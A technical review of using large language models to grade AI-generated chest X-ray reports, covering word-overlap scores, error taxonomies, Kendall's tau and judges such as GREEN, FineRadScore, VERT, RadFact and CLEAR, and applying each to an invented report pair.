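# Large Language Models as Judges of Generated Chest X-ray Reports: How Prompts, Rubrics and Reference Reports Affect Clinical Validity

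## What it means to grade a generated chest X-ray report

A chest X-ray report is a radiologist's written account of a chest radiograph, addressed to the clinician who ordered it. Chest radiography is the most common medical imaging study worldwide. Clinicians use it to look for heart and lung disease and to check that pacemakers, feeding tubes and central lines (catheters in a large vein) are in the right place. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-invasive imaging among US Medicare enrollees grew by 85% between 2003 and 2016, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%. Partly because of this gap, researchers have built AI systems that draft a report from the image.

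Radiologists can judge how good the generated drafts are, but they are in short supply, so developers increasingly give the job to a large language model, a system trained on large bodies of text that can compare two reports. The resulting grade may track harm to the patient, but it may also track wording, length or one hospital's reporting habits, and readers cannot tell which from the grade alone.

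### The report, the draft and the reference

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format that most chest X-ray reports follow in some form. The *indication* gives the reason for the examination, such as fever and cough. The *comparison* lists any earlier studies the radiologist looked at. The *findings* section describes what the image shows, and the *impression* is a short conclusion, with a diagnosis where possible and advice on follow-up where appropriate. The College also asks that the report answer any specific clinical question, which is one reason reports so often mention what the image does not show. For example, if a doctor has just inserted a central line and wants to know whether the needle punctured the lung, the radiologist can answer with "no pneumothorax", meaning no air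 between the lung and the chest wall.

Most report generators write only part of a report. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) writes the findings section. It needs the current frontal image, and it can also take a side view, the previous image and report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections. An image encoder cuts each X-ray into 1,369 small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. The output is a first draft for a radiologist to check and correct.

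Researchers usually grade such a draft, called the *candidate report*, by comparing it with the *reference report* that a radiologist wrote for the same study. The main advantage is that hospitals already have the reference reports, so nobody has to read the images again. The grader does not need to see the images at all. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of the same name, drawn from the records of a Boston hospital. It contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, each with a report written during routine care.

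The radiologists in Boston who wrote the reference reports had a summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier images, and a generator often has less. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) points out that some content of the original report cannot be produced from the image and indication, and it removes that content from the references for some of its measures. The impression is affected most, since it may combine the image with the patient's history. For this reason, *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades only the findings section. Agreement with a reference measures accuracy only so far as that one radiologist's text is correct and complete.

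### Why counting shared words misleads

Early evaluations used scores from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, which measures what share of the candidate's words and word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. If the reference reads "There is no pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lungs, and the candidate reads "There is a pleural effusion", four of the candidate's five words match. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, gives this candidate 0.8, and BLEU-2, which also counts two-word sequences, gives it 0.63. The candidate "The pleural spaces are clear" is correct, but only "pleural" matches, so its BLEU-1 score is 0.2. BLEU-1 therefore scores the incorrect candidate, which could lead to a needle drainage in a healthy patient, four times as high as the correct one.

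*X-ray Made Simple* (2024) gives a similar pair, in which one sentence reports a definite consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid or pus) and the other denies any, yet BLEU-1 still exceeds 0.6. The survey *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) has the reverse case, where two sentences agree but score zero against each other on the usual word-based measures. One says that the heart is of normal size, and the other that no cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) was observed. In the examples of *Diagnostic Captioning* (2021), six word-overlap measures all rated clinically wrong diagnoses well above correct ones. These are examples picked to make a point, so they show that the scores can fail badly, but not how often. The mechanism is general, however, because a word-overlap score gives "no" the same weight as "the", even though "no" can reverse the meaning of a finding in a radiology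 report.

Three later metrics tried to compare clinical content instead:

- CheXbert, the work of Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, added negation: it marks 13 observations, such as edema or pleural effusion, as positive, negative, uncertain or unmentioned, with a fourteenth label for "No Finding", so that "a pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" get opposite labels.
- RadGraph added structure, since it converts a report into a graph of anatomical sites and observations with the relations between them, and the derived score, RadGraph F1, measures how far two graphs overlap.
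- RadCliQ added radiologists' judgment, by combining several automatic scores in a linear formula fitted to the number of errors that radiologists had counted.

Each of these metrics has a weakness. CheXbert's labels don't record side or size, so a small left effusion and a large right one get the same label. RadGraph F1 inherits the mistakes of the program that builds the graphs. According to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, that program scores only about 0.73 to 0.82 against reference annotations, so even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1.0, and published generators mostly score between 0.15 and 0.49. This makes it hard to tell whether a score of 0.25 is bad. RadCliQ gives a score without identifying any errors, and *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as trading interpretability for better agreement with experts.

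### The judge and its three adjustable parts

Here, a *judge* is a language model together with the prompt and scoring rule it uses to grade a candidate report. It can recognise that "the pleural spaces are clear" and "no pleural effusion" mean the same thing, and it can list a report's errors before scoring it. Even with a fixed model, the people who build a judge have three things to decide.

The *prompt* is the full text the model receives. It specifies the task, the order of the steps and the form of the answer, and it may include worked examples. One of the prompts in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) contains short illustrations of each type of error and ten complete assessments, each with counts of clinically significant and insignificant errors and an overall accuracy score. With other prompts, the model only identifies the errors, and a formula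 calculates the score.

The *rubric* is the set of written rules on what counts as an error and how much each error matters. It is usually part of the prompt but can be varied separately, because the same instructions and output format can be used with quite different rules. The *reference* is the text the judge is given as the correct answer. It can be the whole report or one section, in its original wording or cleaned.

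The same candidate report for the same X-ray can receive different grades depending on the rubric and the reference report. Suppose a candidate matches the reference except that it adds "mild degenerative change in the spine", which is common in older patients and of no consequence in this case. A judge will lower the grade if its rubric penalises every *unsupported finding* (a finding in the candidate that the reference lacks), but not if the rubric counts only errors that could change the patient's care. If a radiologist who routinely mentions the spine had written the reference, there would be no discrepancy to grade.

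### Six kinds of error

Most rubrics for chest X-ray judges are based on the six error categories in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023), in which six board-certified radiologists counted the errors of each type in candidate reports. The table applies these categories to an invented reference report that reads, "Small left pleural effusion, larger than on the previous study. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax."

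| Error category | What the candidate might contain |
|---|---|
| False finding | "Small right pneumothorax" |
| Omission of a finding | No mention of the effusion |
| Wrong location | "Small right pleural effusion" |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pleural effusion" |
| Comparison absent from the reference | "Heart size unchanged since the previous study" |
| Omitted change from an earlier study | "Small left pleural effusion", without the growth |

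Wrong location and wrong severity are both *attribute errors*, meaning the two reports name the same finding but describe it differently. Errors in the comparison categories can also matter clinically, because a growing effusion may need treatment that a stable one does not. A model trained on reports that often say "unchanged" can write "unchanged" about a patient whose earlier images it never received.

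Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ReEvalMed* that the scoring tables of at least four judges built on language models (GREEN, GEMA Score, MRScore and ReFINE) are based on these six categories. They find the list clinically reasonable but coarse. It has no proper category for a wrong measurement, a "possible" pneumonia that becomes a definite one, or a report that contradicts itself. Later schemes have added categories. Radiologists used eight in *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, and the judge prompt in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) has twelve. More categories make the error list more informative, but they also give two graders more chances to classify the same mistake differently.

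### Significant and insignificant errors

The categories describe what kind of mistake a draft contains. To record how much the mistakes matter, Yu and colleagues also had their radiologists count clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each category. This distinction follows the American College of Radiology's peer review programme. A *clinically significant error* is one that could change the patient's treatment, follow-up or other management.

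The same category can include both significant and insignificant errors. In the examples from Li and colleagues, calling a mildly enlarged heart "severely enlarged" is a significant severity error, but calling a severely enlarged heart "moderate-to-severe" is an insignificant one. Reporting a 3 cm mass as 8 cm is significant, while reporting a breathing tube as within 0.9 cm of the point where the windpipe divides, instead of 1 cm, is insignificant.

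An error count that ignores whether each error matters clinically can mislead about as badly as BLEU. If one draft misses a pneumothorax and another rounds a measurement and omits an old healed rib fracture, the second has more errors, but only the first could leave a patient with an untreated collapsed lung. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) marks a report as correct, incorrect or missing in each of 12 areas, such as pneumothorax or the outline of the heart, and uses a separate relevance label to show whether a wrong or missing item is consequential.

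The boundary between significant and insignificant errors is hard to write down. Yu and colleagues published the radiologists' counts without reasons, so, as Li and colleagues object, anyone who builds a rubric from those data can see that a radiologist called an error significant but has to guess why. The prompt in *Beyond Scalar Scores* defines significant errors as those that meaningfully alter, mislead or distort clinical decisions, and insignificant ones as differences of style or harmless deviations. It adds a higher "critical" level for reports that contradict themselves, on the ground that contradictions destroy a clinician's trust in the report. That choice is defensible, but it bases the top level on trust rather than harm, so a judge that follows the prompt will rank a contradiction about an old rib fracture above a missed pneumothorax.

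### Kendall's tau

To test whether a judge grades as radiologists do, researchers have both assess the same candidate reports and measure how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is based on how often, across all pairs of reports, the judge and the radiologists put the two in the same order.

Suppose radiologists count 0, 1, 3 and 5 errors in reports A, B, C and D, and the judge counts 0, 2, 1 and 6. Four reports make six pairs. Both sides agree that A is better than B, C and D, and that B and C are each better than D, which makes five pairs. They disagree about B and C: the radiologists found fewer errors in B, the judge fewer in C. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

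tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when the judge orders half the pairs correctly and half incorrectly. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.67 corresponds to 83% of pairs and a tau of 0.5 to 75%.

Real error counts produce many ties, since plenty of reports have no errors or just one. Most studies therefore use a variant, tau-b, which shrinks the denominator to allow for them. With C agreeing pairs, D disagreeing pairs and N pairs in all, of which T₁ are tied in the radiologists' ranking and T₂ in the judge's:

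tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

If the judge above had counted two errors in each of B and C, five pairs would agree, none would disagree and one would be tied in the judge's counts, so tau-b would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

Tau depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that counted 0, 20, 10 and 60 errors in the four reports would also get 0.67, although those counts would be absurd, so a high tau does not show that the judge's error list is right. Many judges return a score on which higher is better, while radiologists count errors, so a good judge of this kind gets a negative tau. Xu and colleagues report the negative values, and other studies flip the sign.

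## Judges that read both reports in one prompt

The most direct way to build a judge is to put the reference and candidate reports in one prompt and ask a language model what is wrong with the candidate. LLM-RadJudge, GREEN and FineRadScore, all from 2024, work this way. They initially relied on large commercial models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. VERT, from 2026, keeps most of GREEN's prompt but derives the score differently.

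An invented pair of reports for a 75-year-old patient shows how these judges differ. The reference report reads, "Small right apical pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion. Calcified aorta." The candidate reads, "Moderate right pleural effusion. Right lower lobe consolidation. No pneumothorax. Calcified aorta."

The candidate report denies the small pocket of air at the top of the right lung, puts the pleural fluid on the wrong side and adds a consolidation. Its only correct finding is the calcium in the wall of the aorta, which is common at 75 and rarely changes treatment.

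### LLM-RadJudge: list the errors, then count them

*LLM-RadJudge* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) scores a candidate report by counting its errors. The prompt asks the model to first list every error it finds when comparing the candidate with the reference, and then add them up. The error categories are the six that Yu and colleagues gave their radiologists, each divided into clinically significant and insignificant errors.

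The team used two stages because language models tend to do better when they write out intermediate steps before giving a number. When GPT-4 did everything in a single step, its agreement with radiologists was somewhat lower. Wang and colleagues describe the prompt but don't print it, so readers can't tell what guidance, if any, the model had on what counts as significant.

The worked example has three errors, so it scores 3, and lower is better. The scale has no upper limit and gives no credit for correct findings, so the correctly reported aorta doesn't affect the score. The error list separates significant from insignificant errors, but each adds one to the total. The total becomes 4 if the judge counts the effusion as two errors, a missing left effusion and a false right effusion, instead of one finding on the wrong side.

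### GREEN: matched findings against significant errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) print their full prompt in *GREEN*. It assigns the model no role and begins with the objective of evaluating a candidate report against a reference by expert radiologists. It then tells the model to count the clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors, and names the same six categories in a line each. It also tells the model to concentrate on clinical findings and disregard writing style. The two reports follow, and then a fixed answer format: an explanation, the significant errors by category with a count and a short description of each, the insignificant errors in the same layout, and a list of matched findings with their number.

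The prompt contains no worked examples and does not define "clinically significant" or "matched finding", so the model has to decide what both terms mean. In the paper's sample answer, the reference describes faint infiltrates (hazy patches) in the "upper middle right field" of the lung, and the candidate places them in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 classed this as a significant location error. Its explanation only restates the difference between the two phrases and mentions no consequence for the patient. A radiologist might well have called the error harmless.

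A short program then reads the counts out of the answer and computes the score:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The score ranges from 0, when there are no matched findings, to 1, and higher is better. Insignificant errors don't enter the formula. Ostmeier and colleagues preferred this score to a plain error count because radiologists choosing between two reports also weigh what each report gets right.

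However, because the score credits correct findings, the same dangerous omission lowers it less in a long report full of normal statements than in a short one. One missed pneumothorax brings a report with three matched findings down to 0.75, but a report with nine only to 0.90. Normal statements count as matches too. In the sample answer, GPT-4 listed "Costophrenic sinuses are clear" (the lower corners of the chest contain no fluid) and "No other notable findings" among three matches.

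GREEN also produces a written summary for a whole test set. It groups similar error descriptions within each category and prints the most typical. In the published sample, the typical false finding is "Small right pleural effusion". This shows developers which false findings the report generator tends to produce.

In the worked example, the aorta is the one match and there are three significant errors:

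GREEN = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

All of that 0.25 comes from the calcified aorta. If the candidate left it out, nothing would match and the score would be 0, although hardly any clinicians would consider the report much worse.

### The matching rule that nobody wrote down

Both reports in the example describe a moderate pleural effusion. A judge could reasonably count that as a matched finding and also record the wrong side as an error. That would give two matches and three errors, for a score of 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. GREEN's prompt does not rule out this reading, and two others are possible.

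| How the judge treats the pair | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effusion is one location error | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| The effusion is a location error and also a match | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| The effusion is two errors, a missing left one and a false right one | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| The judge ignores the consolidation, because only the candidate mentions it | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

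The last row follows from a sentence in the prompt: "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." Read literally, it contradicts the categories for false and missing findings, which by definition appear in only one report. GREEN evidently doesn't apply it literally, because the published summary lists errors of both types, but another model given the same prompt might.

The sample answer supports 0.25, since GPT-4 left the misplaced infiltrates out of its matched findings. Later papers that use GREEN describe the rule in different ways. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which adapts the metric to breast imaging, counts findings that the candidate identifies correctly, so a wrong-sided effusion would not count. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) counts any clinical observation present in both reports, so the effusion could count.

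This matters because it can change which of two reports scores higher. Suppose a second candidate is identical except that it leaves out the effusion. It has one match and three errors, so it scores 0.25. The wrong-sided candidate ties with it in the first row of the table, beats it in the second and loses to it in the third. Which of them is worse for the patient is a clinical question, since a doctor who trusts the wrong side may put a needle into the healthy side, while a doctor who reads nothing about fluid may leave it there. GREEN's ranking of the two depends on how the model counts matches and errors, and the prompt doesn't require it to count them the same way for every pair.

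### FineRadScore: correct the report line by line

*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to correct the candidate report line by line. A program first splits the candidate into numbered lines, roughly one per sentence. The model must then make the candidate agree with the reference in as few changes as possible. It can rewrite, delete or keep each line, and insert new lines for omitted findings. It returns the corrections in JSON, a text format that software can read, and gives each one a severity, a comment and one or more of the six error categories. If the format is wrong, the program repeats the request, up to five times.

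This prompt defines significance much more explicitly than GREEN's does, using four levels with examples. It is a shortened version of the instructions the team gave its own radiologists. The levels are converted to points for each report.

| Severity | Points | Meaning in the prompt | Some of its examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 4 | Immediate intervention | Missed tension pneumothorax (trapped air under pressure), badly misplaced breathing tube |
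| Urgent | 3 | Prompt attention, or the patient may get worse | Missed pneumonia, wrong anatomy for a pleural effusion |
| Actionable, nonurgent | 2 | No short-term action, but a possible effect on health later | Lung nodule that requires follow-up |
| Not actionable | 1 | No likely effect on management | Old rib fracture, mention of an earlier study that doesn't exist |

The prompt also instructs the model to assume that the patients were in intensive care. This suits the Boston hospital data the team used to test the judge, but it is a poor assumption for outpatients. The prompt gives no other information about the patient beyond the two reports. Neither FineRadScore nor GREEN has a field for age in its prompt, so the patient's age of 75 in the worked example doesn't affect either judge.

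Five worked examples follow the definitions. One has no corrections, to show that differences of style don't count. In one example, the comment rates a missed opacity as urgent because the patient has neutropenic fever (a fever with too few white blood cells to fight infection), but neither of its reports mentions a fever. One line of the same example also swaps the correction and the severity. Even with these flaws, the examples consistently improved the judge's performance.

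Applied to the worked example, FineRadScore would make three corrections:

- It would move the effusion to the left, which is an urgent error by the prompt's own example, so 3 points.
- It would delete the consolidation. The prompt doesn't cover this case, but one of the worked examples rates a false report of fluid in the lungs as urgent because a doctor might start unnecessary treatment. By analogy this is also 3 points.
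- It would replace "No pneumothorax" with the small pneumothorax. The prompt puts a missed tension pneumothorax at 4 and leaves small ones out, so the model could choose 3 or 4.

The sum is 9 or 10. Huang and colleagues use the sum when they compare the judge with radiologists' error counts, but elsewhere they use the highest severity in the report, which here is 3 or 4. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report generators, also uses the highest severity, then inverts it so that higher is better. Two publications can therefore both report a "FineRadScore" but calculate it differently. Under the sum, nine harmless corrections count as much as three urgent ones, while under the maximum, a report with one urgent error scores the same as a report with ten.

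FineRadScore produces a corrected report. The FineRadScore paper argues that the number of corrected lines indicates how much editing a radiologist would need to do, and that the severity ratings indicate how much harm the draft could cause. A reader who disagrees with a severity rating can see which sentence it applies to.

### VERT: let the model state the mark

Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, created VERT by adding one item to GREEN's prompt. After producing the same error lists and matched findings, the model gives an overall accuracy score between 0.00 and 1.00, based on the numbers of significant and insignificant errors. The model assigns this score directly, without GREEN's formula. VERT isn't tied to a particular model, because the team ran the same prompt on models from several companies.

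The basic prompt still has no definition of significance and no examples, so the model must now decide without guidance which errors are significant and how much each one lowers the mark. This lets the model mark a report down further for a missed pneumothorax than for a misjudged nodule, whereas GREEN counts every significant error equally. However, nobody can recompute the mark from the errors listed. A model could list the three errors in the worked example and then write either 0.30 or 0.60 while complying with the prompt.

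The other prompts in the same paper show how wide that range is. One variant scores a report as M / (M + 2S + 0.5I), where M is the number of matched findings, S the number of significant errors and I the number of insignificant errors. The worked example gets 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.14. Another variant has a rubric with bands, in which several significant errors put a report between 0.25 and 0.49, or lower if it would mislead a clinician. A third contains sample gradings that start at 1 and subtract 0.15 for each significant error, so a report with three such errors would get 0.55. A mark of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning across these prompts. VERT's free mark agreed with experts better than the formula or the rubric did in most of the team's tests.

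The formula and rubric variants also share an explicit matching rule, which the prompts of GREEN, FineRadScore and VERT lack. Two findings match only if they concern the same condition in the same place and on the same side, so the wrong-sided effusion can't earn credit. Findings that differ only in severity can still match, but they may also produce a severity error.

### Distillation: copying a judge into a small model

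Grading every report with a commercial model is slow. Ostmeier and colleagues measured up to 22 seconds per report pair for GPT-4. They also point out that sending patient reports to a commercial service typically requires removing identifying details and getting approval from an ethics board. To address these problems, they used a four-step form of distillation, which means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the answers of a large one, the teacher.

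1. They paired 100,000 reference reports from six public chest X-ray datasets with candidates, using five methods for 20,000 pairs each. Some candidates were unrelated reports and some were the most similar report available. Others were the original with sentences removed and shuffled, or with a finding's presence, size, severity or location altered. The remainder came from a trained report generator.
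2. GPT-4 graded every pair with the GREEN prompt, and the team kept its complete answers, explanations included.
3. The team gave LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, further training on radiology reports, discharge summaries and medical articles. They call the result RadLLaMA-2.
4. They trained RadLLaMA-2 on the graded pairs until it wrote answers in GPT-4's format.

The student takes 3.75 seconds per pair on one graphics processor, or about one second when it handles four pairs at a time. It runs inside the hospital and gives the same answer to the same pair every time because it chooses words without randomness.

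On 10,000 pairs that the team had set aside, GPT-4 found 3.1 significant errors on average. The RadLLaMA-2 student's error count differed from GPT-4's by 0.70 on average, and its GREEN score by 0.08. Plain LLaMA-2, which had the same final training but no earlier training on medical text, was off by 1.35 errors, so the medical text helped. A smaller student, built on Microsoft's Phi-2, matched GPT-4 more closely than RadLLaMA-2 did, with a difference of 0.63 errors. But on the 200 pairs that radiologists had graded for Yu and colleagues, its error counts were further from the radiologists' (2.08 against 1.54 for RadLLaMA-2), so the team chose RadLLaMA-2.

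Distillation also makes the teacher's decisions harder to change. No radiologist labelled any of the 100,000 training pairs, so GREEN learned GPT-4's decisions about what was significant and what counted as a match, along with the output format. Anyone can change a prompted judge's rules by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as one requiring a finding to be on the same side in both reports, but changing GREEN's rules would mean grading the pairs again and retraining the model.

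Wang and colleagues distilled LLM-RadJudge in much the same way, but on a smaller scale. GPT-4 graded 10,197 pairs of MIMIC-CXR reports, some with very similar wording and most matched at random. They then trained BioMistral-7B, a model already trained on biomedical text, on the results. The trained model agreed with radiologists slightly more than GPT-4 did.

More recent projects have looked for better training labels. *Beyond Scalar Scores* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make two altered versions of each of 2,000 real reports, one with a clinically significant error and one with a harmless change. The instruction given to Claude sets the label, so no model has to predict it afterwards, although what counts as a harmless change still depends on Claude. The paper then trained two small judges, built on Qwen3-8B and MedGemma-4B, on the resulting 4,000 pairs.

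Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on expert scores from 0 to 5 for about 1,500 report texts in RaTE-Eval, a dataset covering nine kinds of imaging. The model outputs only a score with one decimal, without an error list. It graded 444 test pairs in 36 seconds, compared with about 22 minutes for VERT on Claude Opus 4.6, but it agreed only weakly with radiologists on a separate set of chest X-ray reports. For a developer who needs to know what went wrong in a draft, the missing error list is probably a bigger drawback than the weak agreement.

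### What is still in use

GREEN has remained in use more than the other judges, though often in altered form. Xu and colleagues kept it as a language-model judge in their evaluation toolkit, partly because it runs locally, and extended it to other kinds of imaging with a lighter model. *RadJEPA* (2026) uses the distilled GREEN to compare image encoders for chest X-ray report generators. The best encoder leads by 0.018 and 0.017 on the two datasets, which the paper interprets as real clinical improvement. The distilled judge differed from GPT-4 by 0.08 on a typical report, so a lead that small is convincing only if the judge's errors cancel out across many reports, and a consistent bias towards one encoder's style of report would not cancel out.

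Other projects have kept the GREEN formula but changed the prompt, the judge model or the error categories. *Mammo-FM* runs an adapted prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with five kinds of significant error, and the judge returns its counts as JSON. *Findings-aware Language-Image Pretraining for CT Volume Interpretation* (2026) leaves out the two categories about earlier studies, which is sensible because its generator sees only one scan. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* also compares two versions of a generator by their matched findings. The better version has 253 more over 3,039 cases, or about one more for every twelve cases, which the paper calls clinically meaningful. Because the definition of a match is loose, some of those 253 could be on the wrong side of the body. These differences make GREEN scores from different papers hard to compare, even though the formula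 is the same.

FineRadScore is now used mainly on leaderboards and as a baseline for newer judges. Plain error counts like LLM-RadJudge's are also still in use. CheXprompt, another GPT-based judge, sorts errors into the same six categories, and Bologna and colleagues test a version of GREEN that sums its error counts instead of applying the formula.

In the most recent criticism, *RadMatch* (2026) objects that GREEN describes errors in free text that isn't linked to any sentence in either report, and that it keeps no structured record of each finding. In the worked example, a user who gets 0.40 could spot the mistake by finding "moderate pleural effusion" in the list of matched findings. But the answer has no field for which sentences the judge paired or which side each report named, so software can't find such mistakes across thousands of reports.

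## Judges that compare reports finding by finding

GREEN and the other judges that read both reports in one prompt leave it to the model to decide which findings match. RadFact, CLEAR, CRIMSON and RadMatch make that step explicit by breaking each report into single findings, such as "moderate left pleural effusion", and looking for each one in the other report. They compute the score from the individual results, so users can see which findings lowered it. These judges differ in whether a finding on the wrong side gets any credit and whether a harmless omission lowers the score, so they can rank the same two candidate reports in opposite orders.

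The earlier pair of reports for a 75-year-old patient illustrates the differences. The reference reads, "Small right apical pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion. Calcified aorta." The candidate reads, "Moderate right pleural effusion. Right lower lobe consolidation. No pneumothorax. Calcified aorta."

### RadFact: does the other report support this sentence?

Bannur and colleagues built RadFact to evaluate their report generator, MAIRA-2. A language model first rewrites each report as a list of sentences with at most one finding each. A second model then checks one sentence at a time against all the sentences of the other report and decides whether the other report *entails* it, meaning that the sentence must be true if the other report is. The team used GPT-4 to split the reports and Llama-3-70B, an open model, to check the sentences.

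The checks run in both directions and give two scores:

- Logical precision is the share of the candidate's sentences that the reference entails. Unsupported findings lower it.
- Logical recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the candidate entails. Omissions lower it.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, combines them as 2PR / (P + R).

The checking prompt contains ten worked examples. In one, "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "Left basilar consolidation is present", but the reverse doesn't hold because "persistent" adds a claim about an earlier image. The model has to list the supporting sentences before it gives its verdict, which the team found improved performance. According to the documentation for Microsoft's *RadFact*, a consultant radiologist helped to label the examples, and some labels are open to dispute because readers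 differ in how strictly they interpret certain terms.

On this yes-or-no task, Llama-3-70B was right 92.0% of the time and GPT-4 93.2%. Llama-3-70B took about 17 seconds per report and GPT-4 about 27, so Bannur and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy negligible. But each report needs six or seven checks on average, so if mistakes were independent, about two reports in five would contain at least one wrong verdict. When a query fails, for example because the server times out, the program counts the sentence as unsupported. It prints the number of failures at the end of the run, but a user who overlooks that number may mistake failed queries for errors by the report generator.

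In the worked example, the reference supports only one of the candidate's four sentences, the one about the calcified aorta, so precision is 1/4. The candidate supports one of the reference's three sentences, so recall is 1/3.

F1 = 2 × (1/4 × 1/3) / (1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 0.29

RadFact gives no partial credit. The misplaced effusion counts against the candidate twice, since the reference doesn't support an effusion on the right and the candidate doesn't support one on the left. Leaving the effusion out would raise precision to 1/3 and F1 to 0.33. RadFact also penalizes a wrong severity as much as an invented finding.

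RadFact doesn't weigh findings by importance either. If a candidate copied the reference but left out the calcified aorta, precision would be 1, recall would be 2/3 and F1 would be 0.80. F1 would be the same if the candidate left out the pneumothorax instead.

Bannur and colleagues defend the design by arguing that it doesn't depend on a fixed list of error types. RadFact can check any sentence, including an invented mention of a side view, which the six categories of Yu and colleagues don't cover. But its output may not show why a sentence failed. The user gets the supporting sentences when a sentence is supported, but the list of evidence for an unsupported one may be empty, as it is in one of the prompt's own examples. The user learns that "moderate right pleural effusion" failed, but not that the reference has the same effusion on the left.

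Unlike most text-based judges, RadFact can also check the boxes that mark findings on the image, if both reports include them. A supported sentence passes this check if at least half the area of its box lies inside the boxes of the sentences that support it.

### Jev: one question with three probabilities

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, kept RadFact's two-way comparison but changed the answer. Their judge uses Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers and returns a probability for each. A small local model splits the reports into findings. For each finding, Jev answers one question, whether the other report supports it, with probabilities for "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed". The judge then adds up the probabilities of disagreement:

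E = Σ over candidate findings (p contradicted + p not addressed) + Σ over reference findings (p not addressed)

A lower score is better. The second sum leaves out contradictions because the first already counts them. Otherwise, denying a pneumothorax that the reference reports would count as two errors for the same finding.

Suppose Jev gave each of its answers in the worked example a probability of 1. The right effusion, the consolidation and the denied pneumothorax would each add 1. The reference's pneumothorax would add nothing, because the candidate contradicts it. The total would then depend on the left effusion. It would be 3 if Jev classed the left effusion as contradicted by the right one, and 4 if Jev classed it as not addressed. The prompt counts incompatible attributes as contradictions, which favours 3. In practice Jev would probably split the probability between these two answers,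 giving a total between 3 and 4.

This is an advantage over a yes-or-no verdict when the wording is ambiguous, because a doubtful finding adds a fraction of an error. But the basic score doesn't weight errors by severity, so a missing calcified aorta adds as much as a missing pneumothorax. Huang and colleagues also tested a version with seven questions, including one about clinical significance, but used the answers to that question only in separate variants of the score. The one-question version used 43% to 45% fewer input tokens (the units of text that determine the price) and agreed with radiologists about as well. It costs less than three US cents per 100 report pairs, not counting the local model that splits the reports.

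### CLEAR and other judges with fixed lists

RadFact and the Jev judge can assess any finding in a report. Other judges use a fixed list of findings, which makes it easier to see which conditions a generator handles badly across thousands of reports.

CLEAR, from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, turns each report into a table. It covers the same 13 conditions as CheXbert, and a language model marks each one as positive, negative or unclear. If both reports mark a condition as positive, separate prompts extract five attributes from each:

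- *first occurrence*, meaning whether the condition is new;
- *change* since an earlier study;
- *severity*;
- *descriptive location*, such as "left mid lung atelectasis" (a partly collapsed area of lung);
- *recommendation*, such as a follow-up image in four weeks.

The prompts for first occurrence, change and severity are multiple-choice questions, so CLEAR checks whether the answers are identical. The answers for location and recommendation are free text, so it measures their similarity, either by word overlap or by asking OpenAI's o1-mini for a score between 0 and 1. CLEAR gives F1 scores for positive and negative conditions and a separate score for each attribute.

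In the worked example, both reports have a pleural effusion, but the candidate adds a consolidation and misses the pneumothorax. If the judge marks the consolidation only under its own heading, the F1 for positive conditions is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50. The aorta has no row in the table, so it doesn't affect the score. The effusion matches on severity because it is moderate in both reports, so only the location score reflects the wrong side. "Left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" share two of their three words, so ROUGE-L, one of the word-overlap measures that CLEAR offers, gives 0.67. This is the same weakness that made BLEU unsuitable for whole reports, so the score from o1-mini is the safer choice for location.

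Everything in the table depends on the first set of labels. Jiang and colleagues tested this labelling step on 100 MIMIC-CXR reports that three radiologists had labelled independently. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.805 for positive conditions, compared with 0.695 for CheXbert. For negative conditions it reached 0.476, slightly below CheXbert's 0.498. Llama-3.1-70B with five worked examples did much better on negatives (0.744) and nearly as well on positives (0.794), so GPT-4o wasn't the best choice for this step.

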